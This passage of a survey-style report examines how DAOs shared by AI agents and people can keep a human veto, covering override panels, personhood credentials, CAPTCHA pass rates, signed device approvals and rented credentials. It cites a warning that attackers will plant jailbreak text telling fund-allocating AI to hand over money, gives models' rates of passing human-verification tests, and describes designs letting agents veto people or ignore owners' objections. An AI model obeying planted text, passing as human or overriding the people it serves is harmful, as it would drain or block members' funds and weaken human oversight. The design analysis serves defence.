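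Agents that run on the same model may also rank options alike without planning to. Tau can't distinguish them from conspirators, so if the system then fines agents' owners, it may fine some whose agents did not conspire. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the system may also miss real conspirators if they form small blocs or work together only on important votes.

### The Override Panel

Cases reach the Override Panel, AgentCity's human judges, through suspicious rankings, alarms about an agent's behaviour at work, and the judges' own reading of the records. The panel can freeze or unfreeze operations, amend the top layer of rules and order sanctions against agents' owners. When an alarm concerns an agent's behaviour, software freezes the work before the panel meets, so the work stays frozen if the panel is slow to act. A payment from the shared fund, by contrast, goes through if no one objects.

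The minimum quorum is 2f + 1 judges, where f conventionally stands for the number of unreliable members a panel can withstand. Ruan and Zhang set f at 2, which gives a quorum of five, and recommend seven judges. No judge may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A two-thirds majority can take away a judge's deposit.

Judges can't rule on cases that involve their own agents. Lido takes the opposite approach and gives people the right to object because they have something at stake. If all twenty people in the shared fund owned agents that took part in the vote, none of them could judge the payment, and the fund would have to bring in outsiders.

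Ruan and Zhang argue that bribing the panel makes no economic sense. Each judge's deposit equals the value of the mission divided by the number of judges, so an attacker would have to cover the deposits of five of the seven judges, or about 71% of the mission's value. On these figures, the deposits deter only attackers who expect to take less than that, since one who could take the whole value would still gain about 29% of it.

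The design has no defence if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. It also assumes that the official agents, which run the discussions and publish the evidence, are trustworthy.

Ruan and Zhang plan to test AgentCity with 200 agents over 200 rounds, but their April 2026 paper describes the experiments as in progress and contains no results. Halfway through the test, they will add fifteen hostile agents, five of which will submit identical rankings. They predict that the system will catch at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of lawmaking, although blocs with identical rankings are the easiest to detect. Fixed decision rules will simulate the human judges, which Ruan and Zhang admit will make them more consistent than real people. Even a complete success would therefore not show that real judges would notice a bad law in time.

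### Limiting agents' votes instead

A cap on agents' share of the vote takes effect during the count, so nobody has to watch a queue afterwards. Xia and colleagues found no DAO that enforces such a cap. They say it is difficult because the program that counts the votes must identify which ones come from agents, and no current standard guarantees that each participant has only one identity.

A veto also depends on telling humans from agents, but in the shared fund it can tolerate more errors than the one-third cap. Under the cap, the payment fails by 14 to 16. If two of the agents pass as human, the group appears to have 22 people, and the votes of the remaining 78 agents count as 11. The payment then passes by 17 to 16. The same 16 objectors could still veto the payment unless at least 12 agents passed as human. These numbers apply only to this split of the vote, but a few agents passing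 as human can defeat a cap because they escape the limit themselves and raise it for the other agents.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further and gives the agent no vote. Its model covers a single agent that affects a known community. In each period, verified people decide whether the agent may run by spending a special currency to support it or to stop it. Software adds up the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total. If five supporters spend 4 each and one objector spends 36, the supporters' result is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so the supporters win even though they spent only 20 between them.

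An agent needs a bigger lead to start than to keep running. If the thresholds were 70 and 50, a running agent could continue with a lead of 64, but a stopped one could not start. Support must also reach a minimum in every period, so the agent stops if nobody takes part. The result is a signed licence for computing time, and the hardware won't run the agent without it.

Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, where they think fixed safety limits should apply regardless of the vote. They also assume that somebody else has solved the problem of false humans. The main problem they leave open is manipulation, since an agent without a vote can still influence the people who have one.

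### Agents that can veto people

Some software instead gives AI agents a veto. OpenPR is a project tracker for teams of people and AI agents. Its documentation, *Governance Module*, describes five levels of authority for an agent, from observing to acting without human approval. Agents at the top two levels can veto proposals, and a separate setting lets them overrule a consensus among people. A single veto overrides the vote, whatever the count. The agent can withdraw its veto, and any participant can appeal it. Only the project's owner and administrators can change these settings, so agents can't vote to keep these powers.

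OpenPR presents its rules as a way to let agents do more while people set the policies, and it advises caution about giving agents this veto. A stronger reason to give it to them is that they may catch mistakes that people miss. An agent that checks every line of a software upgrade could block a flaw that tired reviewers had approved, and the existing software would keep running in the meantime.

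Agents miss errors too. In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million after a configuration error priced a token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. According to Xia and colleagues, an AI reviewer, human reviewers and reportedly an outside audit had all missed the error.

Agents with a veto could also stop people from changing anything. If each of the eighty agents in the shared fund had one, all twenty people together could not end a bad contract unless every agent agreed. An agent's warning could instead pause the decision and pass it to people for a final decision, as AgentCity's automatic freeze does. That would keep most of the benefit of an agent veto.

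Outsiders may also try to trick the agents. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warning that if AI allocates funds, people will plant a jailbreak (text that makes a model ignore its instructions) and "gimme all the money" wherever they can. An attacker could use similar text to try to make an agent veto a payment to a rival. ForkLog predicts that bots will sort proposals and make recommendations while people keep the veto.

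Handing work to agents may not save much effort. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, suspects that people would spend the time they saved on managing the bots.

### Standing without a vote

Other writers want agents to have some legal standing, mainly to make them accountable. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, envisages agents as "legally identifiable business entities", with a court-like DAO to settle disputes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it likes. One of their examples is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If such an agent causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting a court seize a ship when its owner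 is out of reach.

Xia and colleagues raise objections that apply mostly to voting agents. When an agent's vote causes a loss, it is unclear whether the model's developer, the agent's operator or the DAO should pay. If agents gain enough votes, decisions may reflect the wishes of a few model operators. Among the legal scholars the survey covers, Baeyaert would keep final liability with humans, while Forrest thinks courts should not assume that AI can never have legal status.

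Leibo and colleagues' approach avoids some of these objections because it can separate liability from voting. Under one such arrangement, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage", a court could recover the $50,000 from an agent's own funds even though the agent had no vote on whether to pay it.

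## How a system establishes that a participant is human

Before the shared fund's program cancels a payment, it must verify that every objection came from a human and that no human sent more than one. A system can verify one without the other. One person with sixteen accounts could pass sixteen tests of being human and veto the payment alone. A limit of one objection per passport number would stop that person, but not an agent that had stolen sixteen passport numbers.

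The digital signatures that secure most blockchain votes don't establish that a voter is human or that each voter is a different person. A member signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The system can ask for a signature on a new random number each time, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. This confirms that the sender holds the key. But as *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) points out, one actor can create many keys at almost no cost, and an agent can create them as easily as a person can.

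### Puzzles and conversation

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Designers moved from distorted text to photographs and then to small logic games as programs learned to solve each kind.

AI models now solve many of the logic games too. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one common type, which asks the user to select an animal, and 80% to 90% of a harder type called Bingo. The researchers then designed 27 new types that depend on skills such as following motion, remembering earlier steps and dragging pieces precisely. People solved 98.8% of these, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only types on which a Gemini model had scored below 30% in a trial and people had scored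 above 90%. Newer models have also replaced those tested.

Even 5.9% is a high pass rate if an agent can keep trying. With a new puzzle each time, it would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts, and one pass may be enough to join the register of humans.

Some CAPTCHAs also check how the user reached the answer, for example by recording the path and timing of the mouse. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of ordinary puzzles, but that no model passed more than 45% when the test also checked its actions. But by October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed up to 80% of similar tests, depending on the software that connected it to the screen.

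Models can still fail at puzzles that look simple. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models trying to pick the odd shape out of a set and reconsidering its answers for so long that the puzzle expired. Such failures are hard to predict, so a group can't rely on them to restrict a veto to humans.

Conversation is no more reliable for establishing that a participant is human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time and then had to pick the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

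Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same rules as the human players and let it write its own instructions. Of the judges' 36 final decisions, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the model, but the judges had no dependable method. They did worst when they relied on language, often because they took slang as a sign of a human. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of AI models, so trained judges might beat chance until the next model no longer had those weaknesses.

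### When most accounts are agents

Even an accurate test can let many agents onto the register if agents greatly outnumber people. Suppose a network has a million accounts, 5% of them belong to people, and the test misclassifies 1% of people and 1% of agents. Then 49,500 of the 50,000 people pass, along with 9,500 of the 950,000 agents, so 16% of the 59,000 accounts on the register are agents.

If people held half of the million accounts, the same test would produce a register with only 1% agents. If another 950,000 agents joined the original network instead, the agents' share of the register would rise to 28%, even though the test would be just as accurate.

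The table applies the same arithmetic to pass rates from the CAPTCHA experiments, on the assumption that every agent performs as well as the model named. The 99% human pass rate for the behaviour-checked puzzles is also an assumption.

| Test | People who pass | Agents that pass | Agents' share of the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 1% of the time each way | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| New puzzles from Liu and colleagues, against GPT-5.2 | 49,400 | 56,050 | 53% |
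| Behaviour-checked puzzles, against GPT-5.5 at its best | 49,500 | 760,000 | 94% |

Agents would still make up a majority of the register even with the puzzles that stopped 94% of attempts. To keep agents to 1% of the register, a test could pass no more than about one agent in 1,900.

Requiring everyone to pass the 1% test twice would leave about 95 agents if the errors were independent, but the second round may remove far fewer agents than that implies, because an agent that can solve one puzzle can probably solve another of the same kind. Neither round would detect whether some of the 49,500 human accounts belonged to the same person.

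### Personhood credentials

With a personhood credential, the difficult part of checking that someone is human happens offline. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, base the idea on two things they believed AI could not do: pass as a person in the physical world and break state-of-the-art cryptography. They describe a process that many different systems could follow, and leave open who should issue the credentials and how.

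A person first applies for a credential from an issuer, such as a government or an association, and provides evidence that depends on something offline. They might appear in person or show a passport that required in-person checks to obtain. The issuer makes sure that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one and keeps as little information about them as it can. The credential expires or needs regular renewal, which limits how long a thief or a buyer can use it.

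When the person later joins an online service, their phone or computer proves that they hold a valid credential without showing it. The service checks the proof and makes sure nobody has already joined with the same credential. It sees only a pseudonym, which is different for every service. The issuer can't trace where the person goes, and two services can't tell that they share a user, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

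### Objecting once without giving a name

Members may not want their colleagues, or the owners of the agents, to know who vetoed a payment, yet the program must be able to reject a second objection from the same person. Systems commonly do both with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets anyone check that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it.

At enrolment, the member's phone creates a long random number, called the secret, and never shares it. The phone puts the secret through a hash function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and sends the result to the issuer. Once the issuer has checked the person, it adds the result to a public list.

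If the member wants to object to proposal 57, the phone calculates a one-time tag:

tag = hash(secret, "shared fund, proposal 57")

It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret whose hash is on the public list, and I made this tag from that secret and proposal 57." The fund's program checks the proof, then counts one objection if it has not already received the same tag for this proposal.

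If the member tries to object again, the phone produces the same tag, and the program rejects it. If the member invents a different tag, the proof fails. The tag for proposal 58 will be different, and nobody without the secret can connect the two tags. A pseudonym that stayed the same for all of the fund's proposals, as in the basic scheme of Adler and colleagues, would also prevent double counting, but it would let members see that one person had objected to the last nine payments and perhaps guess who it was.

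The secrecy has limits. If all twenty members object, everyone knows how everyone voted. The phone must create the secret itself, because an issuer that knew the secrets could calculate every tag and identify every objector. A website may also recognize a visitor by their browser. The proof shows only that the sender of the objection had access to the secret, so the sender could be an agent running on the member's phone.

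### Ways of enrolling people

The cryptography counts each entry on the list once, but whether each entry is a different person depends on how the issuer enrolled people. There are four main approaches to enrollment.

| Method | What it establishes | Who the group must trust | Who can enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan or other biometric | This body has not enrolled before | The maker and operators of the scanners, and whoever holds the data | People who can reach a scanner and accept the scan |
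| Government identity | A state has a record of this person | The state, and whoever checks the document | People with valid papers |
| Vouching | Existing members say they know this person | The members who vouch | People who know enough members |
| In-person gathering | This body was in this place at a set time | The organizers and witnesses | People who can attend |

World ID, which began as part of the Worldcoin project, is the best-known system based on irises. An applicant looks into a device called the Orb, which scans their irises and converts the pattern into a number, the iris code. The system compares this code with the codes of people already enrolled, and a close match means the applicant already has an ID. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, reports that as of late 2023, World ID stored the code but not the scan unless the person chose otherwise, and that the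 Orb used lidar and heat sensors to detect fakes.

The project's white paper warned that determined attackers might still fool or compromise an Orb. An attacker with someone's iris data and a good enough fake might then be able to cancel that person's ID and get a new one, and the victim can't change their irises. False matches also become more likely as membership grows. Even if a comparison wrongly matched two different people only once in a billion times, a system with ten million members would turn away about 1% of new applicants as duplicates.

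Most adults in many countries already have government ID, so using it requires the least new equipment. But a state can create records for people who don't exist, and somebody with two nationalities may hold two passports. Checking documents online adds another weakness, because AI can produce a realistic picture of a person holding a driving licence. Many national systems also lack the privacy a secret veto needs. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online, but it isn't designed to hide who signed.

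In a vouching system, such as BrightID or Duniter, members confirm that they know a newcomer. This costs very little and suits communities whose members already know each other. It works less well among strangers, since a few dishonest members can vouch for invented people, whose accounts can then vouch for more. Members who meet newcomers only by video may also vouch for a deepfake.

An in-person gathering relies on each person having only one body. As Ford (2026) describes in *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, people assemble in a closed area before a deadline, the doors shut, and each person receives one token on the way out. Large networks can hold many gatherings at the same time so that nobody can attend two. Encointer runs synchronized meetings of this kind in Zurich. The method needs no biometric data or identity papers, but organizers can hand out extra tokens, and it excludes people who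 are ill, working or far away at the scheduled time.

A gathering also gives people some protection against being forced to hand over their vote. In a system that Ford helped develop, each attendee enters a private booth and prints one real credential and as many fake ones as they like. Both kinds appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count, so someone under pressure can hand over a fake. In a user study, 96% of participants understood the purpose of the fakes, and 53% said they would create one in real life.

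Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, tried to reproduce the effect of an in-person gathering online. Every one to three weeks, all its users went online at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each of which asked which order of pictures told a story. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, and estimated that an unusually quick person could maintain two accounts or, very rarely, three. This is weak evidence that the puzzles would work now, because one of those colleagues, Nikulin, is a founder of Idena and the period ended before today's models existed. The puzzles also did not prevent a few people from controlling many accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, mostly by paying people to pass the tests and hand over their keys.

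The number of users a system has worldwide is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular group. A system with millions of users is no help to a fund whose twenty members live far from a scanner. If those members live in the same town, they could all be enrolled at a single meeting. An open network with members in a hundred countries can't enrol them that way, and in July 2026 Ford still described online power based on one vote per person as "largely unsolved".

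### People without credentials

Any of these methods can exclude people the veto was meant to protect. Suppose four of the fund's twenty members can't or won't enrol. If a veto still takes eleven objections, eleven of the remaining sixteen must object, which is more than two thirds. The group could lower the requirement to nine, a majority of the sixteen, but the four would still have no say. They are also unlikely to be a random sample. They may lack identity documents, be unable to travel, or distrust anyone who wants to scan their eyes, and a payment could affect them differently from the other members.

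Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, partly so that people can choose a method they trust. A member without a passport could attend a meeting, and a member who couldn't travel could ask others to vouch for them. This would probably bring in most of the four. It also gives an attacker more ways in, because a false human needs to get past only the weakest method.

Defenders of verification can also argue that dropping it would protect nobody, since agents could then register as people and use the veto themselves. That is a good reason to have some check, but it doesn't justify excluding a member whom another method could have enrolled. A group that adopts a human-only veto should therefore find out who can't enrol before it sets the number of objections required for a veto.

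### The issuer's power

Even if privacy protections prevent an issuer from seeing how people vote, the issuer can still decide who gets to vote. Suppose one company issues credentials to all twenty members and wants the payment to go through. Without knowing who the sixteen objectors are, it can revoke any ten credentials before the veto window closes. Only ten people can then object, and a veto takes eleven. The company could also invent eleven people and block every payment the fund ever makes. Expiry dates protect members against theft, but they also let the issuer exclude people less noticeably by renewing their credentials slowly.

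A group can remove some of the issuer's power by freezing the register when the agents' vote closes. Anyone on the register at that moment could then object until the ten-day veto window ends, whatever the issuer did. However, a stolen credential would also keep working until then. Freezing the register does not help people whose credentials the issuer refused or revoked before the vote, so members would also need a way to appeal to someone other than the issuer.

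With several issuers, no single one can shut a person out completely, but the same person could be counted more than once. Adler and colleagues propose a limit of one credential per person from each issuer, so with three issuers a person could hold three. They accept this because their main aim is to stop large-scale deception, and somebody with three accounts can do much less damage than somebody with three thousand. For a veto, three is too many, since four people could send twelve objections and block the payment. To catch them, the group would have to link credentials from different issuers to the same person, which the privacy rules are designed to prevent.

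A small group can avoid this problem because its membership need not be secret, even if its votes are. Each of the twenty members could choose one credential and register it in front of the others. The group would then need the issuer only for renewals, which it could also take over. In a large open network, nobody knows all the members, so the network would have to accept a single issuer, some double counting, or less privacy.

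### Lists of agents

Another approach, which might seem easier, is to register the agents and treat everyone else as human. Developers are already building such registries. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that sets up registries for agents' identities, their reputations and the validation of their work. Under another standard, ERC-8126, agents register themselves, go through several checks and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. Only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI and agents had reached final status when the survey appeared in 2026.

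These registries can help people find a reliable agent or trace the owner of one that proposed a bad payment. They can't identify an agent whose operator never registered it. If seventy of the fund's eighty agents register, a program that treats all other members as human will count thirty people, including the ten unregistered agents. Operators also have a reason to leave some agents unregistered. An operator could register one agent to build a reputation and win paid work, and leave another unregistered so that it can vote as a person.

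Punishing operators who don't register their agents would require someone to tell the unregistered agents from people, which is the original problem. A register of humans handles unknown accounts more safely because an account that isn't on it can't veto, so an agent gains nothing by staying off it.

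## How a system establishes that the person acted, and not their agent

Suppose the shared fund's program receives sixteen objections to the $50,000 payment, each from a different credential on the register of humans. The program cancels the payment, but it can't determine from the credentials whether sixteen people decided to object. Some holders may have given their credentials to agents that handle all their notices. Others may have rented theirs to a rival of the contractor, or objected because an employer told them to. A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who used it later.

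Hardware can make it difficult for an agent to object in its owner's place. It does much less to stop people from objecting for money or under pressure, because they press the button themselves.

### An agent with a person behind it

In March 2026, World, the project behind World ID, released AgentKit, a set of developer tools that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove to a website that it acts on behalf of a unique person, without revealing who. World calls this a "human-backed agent". World had verified nearly 18 million people by then, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

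Websites can't reliably tell from the number of agents how many people are behind them. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes World's example of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular tokens and distort the engagement figures. If a site requires proof of who each agent belongs to, even under a pseudonym, it can set a limit per person.

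A shop often needs to know only which agents act for the same person. Suppose it has 500 pairs of a popular shoe and sells one pair per customer. Somebody who sends a hundred agents still gets one pair, and the shop doesn't mind if they were asleep when the agent ordered. The customer can set the size and the highest price in advance. If the agent chooses badly, the customer bears most of the cost and can probably return the shoes. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes a later expansion of AgentKit meant for shopping and reservations.

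A missed veto is different because all the members share the cost, and the contractor may not give the money back. The members also have a veto because they don't fully trust agents' judgment. If the fund accepted human-backed objections, it would be holding a second vote among agents, limited to one per person.

Designers of payment systems already distinguish a person's actions from those of their agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has a "Human Present" mode in which the customer sees the final basket and approves it. The screen showing the basket must run on predictable code, without a language model. In the "Human Not Present" mode, the customer approves a set of limits beforehand, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant's software then checks the purchase against the limits.

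The veto is for proposals that nobody thought to write a rule about, so limits of this kind would add little to it. A member could instruct an agent to object to every payment above $20,000, but the members could just as well write that cap into the fund's program, which would enforce it without agents or objections.

Even AP2's Human Present mode is looser than a veto requires. It lets the merchant accept an approval because the agent's provider is on a list of trusted providers, instead of checking the customer's own credential. A veto system that did the same would rely on the agent company's word that a person was present.

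### A human-present objection, step by step

In a stricter system, the member first registers a device, such as a phone or a small hardware wallet. A chip in the device creates a signing key. In a process called attestation, the manufacturer's signature confirms which type of chip created the key and whether the owner can copy the key off the chip. The fund's program checks the attestation and links the key to the member's personhood credential.

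When the agents pass proposal 57, the device gets the text from the fund, and its own screen shows the amount, the recipient, the closing time and the choice to object. The member's usual assistant can summarize the proposal elsewhere, but the final display has to be independent of that assistant. Otherwise, the member would be relying on an agent's account of what they were vetoing.

The chip signs only after the member presses a button or gives a fingerprint. The signed message contains the proposal's number, a hash of its text, the word "object" and a fresh random number from the fund. This ties the signature to one decision, so nobody can reuse it against proposal 58. The program checks the signature and the one-time tag, then adds one objection to the total.

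To keep objections secret, the phone would also need to produce a zero-knowledge proof that some registered device signed the message, without revealing which one. This makes the system more complicated.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, proved that a trusted device outside the agent's reach is necessary but not sufficient for a service to be sure that a person approved an action. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop". Much depends on the key, and on whether the owner is trying to keep control or to give it away:

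| Key on the device | If the owner acts honestly | If the owner wants an agent to approve for them |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Service can't rely on it | Service can't rely on it |
| Attested, but the owner can copy it out | Service can rely on it | Service can't rely on it |
| Attested, and nobody can copy it out | Service can rely on it | Service can rely on it |

A human-only veto needs the method in the last row, a key that can't leave the device. Members who lend their credentials to agents are usually busy people rather than attackers, and the fund can't tell which members have done it. With that key, the member has to be involved in each objection, even if they would rather not be.

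Breckenridge and colleagues show that this is practical with phones and hardware wallets already on sale, and they built a prototype for these devices. A place, such as a bank branch, can also serve as the trusted device. If the fund's twenty members live in the same town, they could meet and raise their hands.

Their proof assumes that an agent can't physically operate the device. It doesn't cover an owner who hands the device to somebody else or approves everything without reading it. It also protects against false approvals but not lost ones. That is the right priority for a system of prior approval, because the money stays in the fund if a message goes missing. Under a veto, however, a lost objection helps the payment go out. The fund should therefore publish the tags of the objections it has received, so that members can check for their own, and offer a second way to send an objection.

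### What a touch or a fingerprint proves

Many phones and security keys already support part of this procedure through WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. W3C's *Web Authentication* describes how a website sends a challenge and a device called an authenticator replies with signed data. W3C, which sets web standards, published WebAuthn's third version as a finished standard on August 25, 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

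The signed reply includes two yes-or-no signals about the user. "User presence" means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. "User verification" means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The check happens on the device, and the website receives only the result.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
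| User presence | Somebody touched the device | Who it was, and what they had read |
| User verification | The person knew the PIN or matched a stored fingerprint or face | That they are the person who enrolled in the fund, and what they had read |
| Attestation | The key belongs to a known type of device | Who has the device now, and whether they are acting freely |

User verification doesn't show which enrolled person acted. If a couple have both stored their fingerprints on a shared tablet, either can produce a positive signal, and the fund can't tell which of them did. Such signals are also only as reliable as the device that sends them, so they are weak evidence without attestation. And many passkeys aren't tied to one device, since cloud services copy them between the owner's devices.

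Neither signal establishes what the member saw. The fund can build the challenge from the text of proposal 57, which ties the signature to that text, but a typical security key has no screen. The member reads the proposal on a computer that an agent may control, then touches the key. This is usually good enough for a login, because the user knows which site they meant to visit. But a member objecting to the fifty-seventh proposal of the month needs the device to show which proposal the signature applies to.

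### Two drafts from 2026

Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, deal with parts of the problem. Both are Internet-Drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months at most. The IETF has not adopted either proposal as a standard.

Sato's draft *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a controller that freezes an agent's work when a decision needs human judgment and keeps it frozen until somebody decides or time runs out. The controller sends the question to a named person and, if they don't reply, to the next person on a list. The agent can't opt out, because the controller is separate software. The draft expires on December 30, 2026.

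The freeze is closer to prior approval than to a veto, since the work stops until someone answers. It would suit the few payments that a group considers too dangerous to allow just because nobody objected, although the group would still have to choose what happens if nobody answers in time.

Sato also tries to detect people who approve without thinking. In one example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver's time on each has fallen from 45 seconds to under three, so the controller blocks further approvals for half an hour. The shared fund could do something similar with objections, but it would have to pause the veto window during the break, because the window could otherwise close before people were allowed to object again.

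The other draft, *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026), describes how to trace an agent's actions back to a person. A signed record shows that someone passed a live biometric check when they gave the agent its authority. If that agent passes some of its authority to a second agent, and the second to a third, each link must keep a reference to the record. Anyone who checks the third agent's action can then confirm that a person started the chain, and must reject the action if the record is missing or the person has revoked it.

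This gives good evidence that an action is human-backed, but not that it is human-present, because the check happened when the chain began and the agents may act days later. Zagarella also covers what the draft calls "chains of length zero", where the person signs directly, without an agent. Even then, the check concerns the moment when the key was bound to the person. For a veto, the fund would have to require a new check for each objection.

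The draft also has a different aim from a secret veto. Its rules let authorized overseers find out who the person was. That is useful if an agent causes harm and somebody must answer for it, but it might discourage a member from blocking a payment the overseers wanted.

### When people rent themselves out

The best evidence of what happens to credentials after enrolment comes from Idena, the blockchain whose users regularly proved they were human by all solving picture puzzles at the same time. Its designers had tried to prevent people from selling their accounts by locking up 20% of each account's rewards. Anyone with an account's private key could withdraw these rewards and close the account, so a buyer risked losing the account to the seller, who still knew the key.

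Operators also controlled Idena accounts by paying people to pass the tests. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 participants, who were paid in local currency. An account's reward fell as low as $2 to $14 per round, for perhaps half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated median hourly incomes of $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. Operators could therefore pay people the local rate and still make a profit.

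To measure how far this had gone, the researchers examined transactions for all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same instant or in quick succession, and for rewards that flowed from members to the operator. With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed both patterns, which suggested that the operators held the members' keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had only 23 operators.

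By May 2022, those 23 controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The true total may have been higher, because the researchers did not analyse 84 pools of intermediate size, which had another 21.5% of the accounts.

The transactions can't show what the members understood or wanted. Some might have knowingly given an operator their keys to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most had not, partly because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. They also had admissions from two operators who together had about 14% of the accounts, and photographs of children taking the tests for an Egyptian pool. The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong, but it is much less certain how many of the people behind them were deceived.

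Idena tried several remedies. Warnings added to the test pages in December 2020 had little effect. In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join a pool openly. Operators no longer had to pay to run separate software for each account, but the whole pool got only one vote. This worked well for voting. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the votes, while accounts outside any pool held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. But pools had become cheaper to run and still collected rewards for every member, and in less than a year the share of accounts outside pools fell from 62% to 27%.

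Idena's rule of one vote per pool would be hard to apply to a veto, because Idena's operators declared their pools to save money. Someone who rents eleven credentials to block the fund's payments has no such reason to declare them. In May 2022, Idena instead linked influence to the amount each account had locked up, with diminishing returns for larger sums. Ohlhaver and colleagues say this reduced the incentive to control other people's accounts but created new difficulties.

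World has considered checking users again when they use their World ID, either at one of its scanners or with face recognition on their phone. World conceded in its white paper that the phone option couldn't give absolute assurance, because it can't fully trust a phone that belongs to the user. People have also bought and sold World IDs, which were alleged in 2023 to cost as little as $30.

Keys that can't leave a device would make rented objections slower to gather and easier to notice. An operator who holds 500 people's keys can send 500 objections in a second. Without the keys, the operator has to reach all 500 people before the veto window closes, and each of them has to press the button. This is not much of an obstacle for a small group, though, and eleven people are enough to block any payment from the fund.

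A buyer also wants proof that members did as they promised, and the published tags can provide it. A member who uses a tag to check that the fund counted their objection can show the same tag to whoever paid for the objection, or to an employer who demanded it. Removing the tags would make bribery harder but leave members unable to spot a lost objection. One way to ease this conflict is to offer fake credentials to people under pressure, as Ford's system does.

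### The case for handing over the vote

Some designers think people should be free to delegate, and that it is a mistake to force them to act in person. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed personal agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs for them. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a forum post opposing the idea, Buterin wanted to raise turnout and reduce dependence on large token holders.

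If the shared fund's agents pass two hundred proposals a month and each takes five minutes to read, every member has almost 17 hours of reading a month, which many won't do. An agent that knows its owner distrusts a certain contractor could catch a payment to that contractor in a proposal the owner would never have opened. BGIN's *Proof of Personhood*, an outline for a working group on the subject, says that such an agent "isn't a sybil attack" but "augmented human agency". On that view, refusing the agent's objection silences the owner.

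BeTrueCore would instead let AI read the records and leave all the voting to people. The design has not been built, but it illustrates Buterin's point well because each participant would make seven decisions a day, which could take one to two hours.

*Bit-politeia* (Yang, 2026) takes delegation much further than Buterin's proposal. It proposes an online community that rewards scientific research, whose members can take part only through their agents. The agents discuss each piece of work, judge its value and decide on a payment in the community's own currency. They give first priority to promoting science and innovation worldwide, second to the community's prosperity, and third to the interests of the person they represent.

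Suppose a member of this community thinks the agents are about to reward a worthless paper. The member can tell their agent, which may take up the objection but may also disregard opinions it considers irrational or contrary to its main aims. Yang wants to keep personal bias and conflicts of interest out of the judging. This rule would filter out a member who objects out of jealousy, but also one who is right when all the agents are wrong. Since the member can act only through their agent, the design has no room for a human-only veto.

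Buterin's agents would vote as their owners wished. The argument against giving them the veto is that it would then no longer be a check on agents. If the twenty members' personal agents run on the same model as the eighty agents, they will probably make the same mistakes about a payment, however faithfully each has learned its owner's wishes. Personal agents built on other models would do better, but they would still make some of the same mistakes.

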